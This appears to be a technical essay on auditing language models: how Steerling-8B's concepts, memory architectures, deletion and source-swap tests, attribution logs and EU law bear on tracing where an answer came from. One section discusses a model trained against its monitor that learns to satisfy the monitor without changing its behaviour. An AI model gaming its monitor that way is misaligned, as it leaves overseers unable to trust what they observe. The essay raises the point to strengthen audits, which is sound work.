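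Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* argues that building a model for control is better than searching for controls afterwards, partly because every logit is a linear function of the concepts. Linear effects can be predicted and added together. But the steering method changes the running vector in earlier layers, and its effects then pass through attention and FFNs, which are nonlinear, so we can't predict the result from the output layer's equation.

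Guide Labs also used concepts to block harmful answers from the base model, which had no safety training. It reports that suppressing concepts and copying the concept activations of a refusal reduced harmful outputs from 80% to 29% on a set of harmful prompts. This is a useful demonstration of control, but the post gives no figure for how often the same intervention made the model refuse harmless requests.

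### Could the labels be right and the explanation wrong?

A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The post compares this to the "Most Forbidden Technique", an AI safety term for training a model against the tool that monitors it. Such a model may learn to satisfy the monitor without changing its underlying behaviour. Steerling-8B's training loss rewards the model when its final vector reveals which labelled topics are present, but the model could do this and still reach its answer by some other means.

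In the August paper, Madsen and colleagues reply with a definition of faithfulness. They require that the credited variables help produce the output, that the variables' scores predict the effect of changing them, and that training prepared the model for such changes. They also require that each concept's name describe its variable accurately and that the concepts account for enough of the prediction. In their view, the additive layer meets the first two requirements by design. They add that this guarantee covers only specified questions about the model and doesn't make the whole network understandable.

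This answers part of the objection. Removing a concept's term while holding the rest of the final sum fixed changes the logit by exactly the stated amount, so the concept has a causal effect at that step. The claim that concepts help produce the output has weaker support, because without such an edit the sum equals $h$ whatever the concept activations are.

A score can also be correct but have a misleading name. Madsen and colleagues call this concept leakage and give the example of a "sports" variable that also carries information about gender. During pretraining, they limited leakage by often replacing the model's own concept activations with the labelled ones, so that the model had less opportunity to encode other information in them. They phased out the replacement in the next stage because no labels are available when people use the model.

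To check the names, a language model rated how well each known concept matches the tokens it raises most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means the tokens partly represent the concept and 4 means they mostly do. The names are informative on average but not reliable enough to accept without checking. Instruction training increased the measured overlap between the known and unknown parts from 1.55 to 2.86, so the division of credit between them is less clear in the instruction-trained version.

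The researchers could test the objection more directly by training a control model on shuffled concept labels and giving both models the same interventions. If changing concepts altered answers on the relevant topics much more selectively in the correctly labelled model than in the control, that would be evidence that the labels describe something the model uses. Madsen and colleagues compare models with and without concepts but report no such control. They argue that a fixed list of concepts reduces the problem of non-unique explanations because every training run has to use the same vocabulary, but two runs could still use the same word for different internal processes.

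Even accurate concept names would leave the main part of the computation unexplained, because the exact split applies to the final vector, after 32 layers of attention and FFNs have produced it. In the Berlin case, those layers can draw on the document, the weights or both, and the concept module receives only the result. "German cities" may then be active because the earlier layers have already selected Berlin, in which case the concept describes the answer without explaining how the model reached it.

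## What an auditor can check in each design

Steerling-8B splits each logit exactly, but only after its earlier layers have mixed the document with knowledge from the weights. The other designs also make some quantity exact and have similar limits in different places, so an auditor has to know which claims each exact quantity can support.

Engram is the largest of these designs now in use. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek built it into a model whose lookup tables alone hold 196 billion parameters, more than seven times the total size of the model that Cheng and colleagues tested. DeepSeek left out the convolution that mixed entries from earlier tokens because its benefit didn't justify the extra complexity. Qwen's version keeps it, as *Let the Gate Decide* notes. Each of DeepSeek's two modules reads 24 table rows per token, eight for each phrase length from two to four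 tokens. Without the convolution, an auditor who has the gate values from a run can split what a module adds at each token into one term per row.

| Design | What it separates | Where the paths merge | Exact quantity | Main leak | Reported cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated memory in attention | Older text from recent text | Inside the attention heads | Memory and recent-text terms in one head's output | Later heads carry retrieved content | Extra memory lookups | 8 billion parameters |
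| kNN-LM | Datastore from transformer | Final probabilities | Memory's share of a token's probability | Tokens chosen with the memory's help become context | A search per token and about 300 GB of storage | About 250 million in the original tests |
| Dual-Stream, default mode | Attention output from FFN output | FFN inputs, queries and keys in every layer | Each stream's direct part of a logit | FFNs process copied text | Loss up about 3%, plus 2.5% to 8% for limits on mixing between heads | About 23 million (29 million in the abstract) |
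| Late Fusion | Original embeddings from everything computed later | FFN inputs, queries and keys in every layer | The piece of an embedding that a head copies | Attention and FFNs write to one stream | Loss up 5.2% | 18.5 million |
| MemoryLLM | FFNs from context | Residual stream, in every layer | The vector an FFN adds for a token | Embeddings and attention also hold facts | Perplexity up 12% at equal total size | About 1.2 billion |
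| Engram | Phrase lookups from other weights | Residual stream, in two layers | The rows read and the vector added | Other weights hold facts, and later layers reuse the vector | Up to 2.8% slower generation | 196 billion in the tables alone |
| LMLM and Co-LMLM | Marked facts from the weights | The context, where software inserts a value | The value a lookup returned | Unmarked facts stay in the weights | Annotation of the training text | 382 million trained from scratch |
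| Steerling-8B | Concepts from one another | All layers before the concept module | Each concept's part of a logit | The residual, and mixing in earlier layers | Scores about 10% below similar models, with no matched control | 8 billion |

The costs are not directly comparable, because the developers used different baselines, data and model sizes.

### Which of the four runs each design allows

The designs also differ in what an auditor can switch off. In the table below, "memory alone" means the auditor removes the document but keeps the question.

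| Design | What counts as memory | Both | Memory alone | Context alone | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, Dual-Stream, Late Fusion, Steerling-8B | All knowledge in the weights | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gated memory in attention | Stored older text | Yes | Yes | Approximate | Approximate |
| kNN-LM | Datastore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MemoryLLM | FFN tables | Yes | Yes | Approximate | Approximate |
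| Engram | Phrase tables | Yes | Yes | Approximate | Approximate |
| LMLM and Co-LMLM | Database | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Approximate" means that closing the path puts the model in a state that rarely or never occurred in training. This problem may be smaller in MemoryLLM than in an ordinary transformer. *MemoryLLM* reports that scaling down the FFNs' output did less damage in MemoryLLM, and that the tables in its later layers contributed little.

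A "yes" under "context alone" applies only to the store named in that row. With its datastore off, kNN-LM still has everything its transformer learned, and a Co-LMLM without its database can still answer some factual questions. None of these designs lets an auditor run a model that can read but has no stored facts.

### Switch off one path

An auditor can test whether a path is closed by asking for information the model could get only through that path. Suppose the auditor puts 300 randomly generated access codes in a database, blocks lookups and asks for the codes. The design passes if the model recovers no more codes than it would by guessing, and if its answers to unrelated questions change by no more than a margin set in advance. Without the second condition, a model too badly damaged to answer anything would pass.

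The number of attempts matters, because failing to find a leak doesn't prove that there is none. If the model recovers no codes in 300 independent attempts, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true recovery rate is below about 1%. With no recoveries in 20 attempts, the upper limit is about 14%.

Testing paths inside the network requires further controls, because other components can compensate for the one the auditor removed. An auditor could follow Kerce and Fox, who scaled their heads' outputs down in steps from full strength to zero and compared the result with suppressing random heads. If the effect appears only at exactly zero, damage from an unfamiliar input is a likely explanation.

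### Delete a fact and ask for it in several wordings

After deleting a fact, the auditor should ask for it directly, in reverse, as a sentence to complete and in another language, and should also ask questions whose answers imply it. The design passes if the model does no better on any of these tests than a reference model that never had the fact, and if it still answers questions about related facts. The auditor should score each wording separately because an average can hide a failure. If the model recovers a fact half the time in one wording and never in four others, the average is only 10%, but anyone who uses the first wording can still get the fact half the time.

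In an LMLM, the auditor also has to read the lookup log for each question. If a lookup still returns the deleted value from a duplicate entry, which can happen with the approximate matching Zhao and colleagues use, the deletion was incomplete. If the model still gives the value when no lookup returned it, the model recalled, inferred or guessed it.

For real facts, a reference model trained without them rarely exists. Without one, the test can show that a fact remains, but failing to recover a fact doesn't establish that it is gone.

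### Swap one source and hold the other fixed

Suppose a document and a database entry both name Berlin as the capital, and the log credits the document. The auditor changes "Berlin" to "Bonn" in the document alone, then in the entry alone. The log passes if the answer changes to "Bonn" in the first run and stays "Berlin" in the second. If neither change affects the answer, the auditor changes both at once. An answer of "Bonn" then suggests that either source alone was enough to keep the answer as "Berlin". If the answer is still "Berlin", that suggests it came from the model's weights.

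Changing the document can also reduce what Engram's table contributes, even if no row changes, because Engram's gate responds to context. To control for this, an auditor with access to activations can repeat the run with the gates held at their original values. The first run shows how the system responds to the changed document, and the second shows how much of that response doesn't depend on changes in the gates.

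### Check that recorded contributions predict effects

If a log assigns contributions to sources or components, those numbers should predict what happens when the auditor removes or changes them. Madsen and colleagues make this part of their definition of faithfulness. For a set of interventions $i$, with predicted change $\hat\Delta_i$ and measured change $\Delta_i$, one simple measure is

$$\text{error} = \frac{\sum_i |\hat\Delta_i - \Delta_i|}{\sum_i |\Delta_i|}$$

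A log that always predicted no change would have an error of 1. The design passes if the error on interventions the auditor chose stays below a limit set in advance, such as 0.2.

A high rank correlation between predicted and actual effects is too weak a standard. Suppose the log lists predicted logit drops of 2, 1 and 0.5 for removing three components, but the actual drops are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15 because later layers compensate. The ranking is perfect, but each predicted drop is about 3.3 times the actual one, a relative error of 2.3.

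The arithmetic of some designs guarantees that they pass part of this test. In kNN-LM, an auditor can use the logged probabilities to calculate exactly how removing the memory changes the next token's probability. In Steerling-8B, an auditor can use the concept scores to calculate the effect of editing the final sum with the residual held fixed. The test is informative where passing isn't guaranteed, such as for a whole answer from kNN-LM or for concept steering in Steerling-8B's earlier layers.

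### From a logged answer to a verdict

In an invented example, a health insurer's assistant has a fact database and also retrieves documents. A user asks when the Harbour Street clinic closes on Fridays, and the assistant answers "5 p.m." The log shows a database lookup that returned "5 p.m.", and the prompt contained a clinic leaflet with the same time. The insurer claims that the answer came from the database, and that deleting the database entry and the leaflet would remove the fact from the system.

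The auditor first replays the original prompt to confirm that the answer and the lookup match the log, then varies the sources:

| Leaflet | Database | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 p.m. | 5 p.m. | 5 p.m. |
| 5 p.m. | 4 p.m. | 4 p.m. |
| 6 p.m. | 5 p.m. | 5 p.m. |
| 5 p.m. | Lookup blocked | 5 p.m. |
| Removed | Lookup blocked | 5 p.m. in 9 of 20 samples |

When the database and the leaflet disagreed, the answer followed the database. The auditor therefore marks the claim about the database **supported** and the claim that the answer depended on the leaflet **rejected**. The run with the lookup blocked doesn't change either verdict, because it shows only that the model had another way to reach the same answer.

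The claim about deletion is harder to check. With both sources removed, the model still outputs "5 p.m." in 45% of samples, but this could be a guess, since many clinics close at five. As a control, the auditor asks about a clinic that doesn't exist and gets "5 p.m." in 8 of 20 samples. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −26 to +36. The verdict is **undetermined** because the model may have retained the real clinic's hours or may just be producing a common closing time.

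The auditor would need many invented clinics for comparison, because the model may guess differently for different clinic names. Asking the same two questions thousands of times would not account for that variation. The test would also work better on a fact that is harder to guess, such as the clinic's telephone number.

### When a longer log can't settle the question

Behnam (2026) proves in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* that an auditor cannot always replace these experiments with a log of ordinary use, however long. The paper considers an assistant with stored memories, such as notes or passages. In each episode, the assistant retrieves some of them, answers, and succeeds or fails. Behnam examines whether the log determines each memory's Shapley value, averaged over the questions that users ask.

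The theorem assumes that the chance of success depends only on the question and which memories the assistant retrieved. If the assistant always retrieves exactly $k$ memories, as in top-$k$ retrieval, an auditor cannot determine any memory's value from the log. This holds for any number of episodes, whether or not the memories interact.

The reason is easiest to see when memories contribute independently. Let $b$ be the success rate with nothing retrieved and $w_i$ the value of memory $i$. For every retrieved set $S$ of size $k$ and any number $s$,

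$$b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i = (b - ks) + \sum_{i \in S} (w_i + s)$$

Raising every memory's value by $s$ and lowering the baseline by $ks$ therefore leaves every prediction unchanged.

For example, suppose a store holds two memories, A and B, and the assistant always retrieves one of them. It succeeds 80% of the time with A and 60% of the time with B. All of these explanations fit the log perfectly:

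| Success with nothing retrieved | Value of A | Value of B | Predicted success with A | Predicted success with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 points | 10 points | 80% | 60% |
| 10% | 70 points | 50 points | 80% | 60% |
| 90% | −10 points | −30 points | 80% | 60% |

An auditor can tell from the log only that A is worth 20 points more than B, not whether either memory helps. The log fills the cells for A alone and B alone in the four-condition table, but leaves "neither" and "both" empty.

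If the assistant sometimes retrieved both memories and then succeeded 90% of the time, only the first row would fit, provided the memories contribute independently. But if A and B overlap, the assistant might succeed 80% of the time with both and 10% with neither. The additive formula would then give a baseline of 60%, with 20 points for A and 0 for B, while the true Shapley values are 45 points for A and 25 for B. If pairs of memories can interact, the log must include cases with at least three different numbers of memories retrieved. With only two memories, it must therefore include cases where the assistant retrieved neither.

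Behnam checked 55 configurations of 14 standard memory benchmarks and found none that determined the value of a single memory. Standard software would still return a number for each one, without indicating that the solver, rather than the data, had determined part of it.

The proposed remedy, LEDGER, reports a value with a confidence interval when the log determines that value, and "undetermined" otherwise. It treats memories that always appear together as a single unit, because the log can determine at most their combined value. It also changes future retrieval by sharing one store across questions, varying the number of memories retrieved, and reserving part of each retrieval for relevant memories that the assistant has rarely used.

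Varying only how many memories the assistant takes is not enough, because if it always takes the top three, five or eight from the same ranking, each smaller set is contained in the larger ones. On HotpotQA questions with a shared store, this approach determined 0.1% of the memory values, compared with 79.7% under LEDGER. Accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points on HotpotQA and rose by 2.7 on a set of long conversations. These figures exclude the accuracy lost by sharing a store, which was 15.7 points on another benchmark, so a company that now keeps separate stores could lose much more accuracy by switching.

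The theorem applies to an auditor who can only read the log. One who can also rerun a question with no memories, or with both, can fill in the missing cells directly. LEDGER's values are averages over many questions, so even a precise value doesn't establish whether a memory influenced a particular answer.

### Following a claim through earlier turns

In a long conversation, the source of a claim may lie many turns back. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline's assistant that tells a customer in turn 28 that travel insurance will provide a full refund. The assistant worked this out in turn 24 from the health reason the customer gave in turn 23 and a booking record retrieved in turn 9. It found that record using the user ID from turn 3.

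Ordinary attribution, applied once to the claim in turn 28, gives the highest score to turn 27, which confirms the cancellation but contains nothing about insurance. It also misses turns 3 and 23 because the assistant had already incorporated their content into its own later messages.

Tokengeist repeats the attribution step by step. It scores all earlier turns for their influence on the claim and keeps up to three. If one of these is an assistant message, it traces what that message depended on. If one is a tool's result, it moves to the assistant's request that produced the result. A branch ends at a user or system message, or after eight steps.

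Tang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,970 claims from 685 conversations and tested the method on 3,592 of the claims, using the rest for tuning. In the larger of two collections, the two strongest scoring methods found an average of 18% of the original sources when applied once and 87% when applied recursively. The reconstructed routes were less accurate. With Qwen2.5-7B's attention weights as the score, the F1 for individual links between turns, which falls when links are missed or spurious, rose from 20.6 to 55.0 out of 100.

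These results don't establish which turns caused the answer. Language models produced the reference routes, and people checked samples and resolved some disagreements. A version of Tokengeist that compared only text similarity, without reading any model's internals, still found 76.5% of the original sources in the same collection. Much of the task is therefore finding where the information appeared earlier, and the model may not have used that earlier text.

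Tokengeist also has no way to trace an answer to knowledge stored in the model's weights. If the insurance rules came from the weights, the method would still search earlier turns for a source. By default, a turn doesn't need a minimum score to be kept as one.

The swap test also works differently in a conversation. If the auditor edits the insurance field in turn 9 but leaves turn 24 as recorded, the final claim may stay the same because the assistant's earlier conclusion is still in the context. To measure the full effect, the auditor has to regenerate every assistant turn after the edit, but the user's recorded replies may no longer fit the new turns. When Tang and colleagues had Llama regenerate the assistant's turns in the larger collection, without any swap, the complete reference route remained for only 398 of 3,099 claims.

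### Access and independent checks

| Check | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Switch off an external store | Outputs and a switch that the auditor controls |
| Switch off a path inside the network | Weights, or a service that changes activations on request |
| Delete a fact | Outputs, lookup logs and write access to the store, plus weights or a training run to build a reference model |
| Swap a source | Outputs and control of the document and store, plus activations to hold gates fixed |
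| Compare contributions with effects | Logged contributions and outputs after interventions, plus activations or weights for internal components |
| Find undetermined memory values | Retrieval logs |
| Trace a claim through a conversation | The transcript and any suitable open-weight model |

The auditor can run the last check without the weights of the model that produced the conversation. Most of Tang and colleagues' tests traced text that a different model had written. But attention in a substitute model shows how that model reads the transcript, not what happened inside the original.

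A developer's own log needs independent checking even if nobody has falsified it. It may come from a different version of the model, omit facts that the weights supplied without a lookup, or list a value that entered the context but that the model ignored. An auditor can confirm that kNN-LM's logged probabilities add up to the reported total, but this does not show that the model produced them, because invented numbers can also add up to that total.

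Developers also choose which results to emphasize. Kerce and Fox's abstract, for example, compares their model with the worst-scoring alternative instead of the standard transformer. An auditor needs the underlying records to notice such choices, just as a reader of the paper needs the full results.

To check a log, an auditor can first have the developer commit to its contents, for example by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the file. The auditor then picks entries at random and replays them on the deployed weights, along with planted facts that the developer doesn't know about. If the developer offers only a remote service, the auditor also has to establish that it runs the same model customers use.

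### Legal duties

European law requires much less than these tests. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system's operation. Articles 19 and 26 generally require those logs to be kept for at least six months. When a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, Article 86 gives that person a right to an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. None of these articles requires a company to attribute an individual output to the context, a database or the weights. Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to have personal data erased on listed grounds, subject to exceptions, but it prescribes no test of whether a model can still produce the data. A duty to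 undergo an audit doesn't by itself require anyone to trace individual outputs, so whether Illinois SB 315 requires this depends on the scope it sets for its audits.
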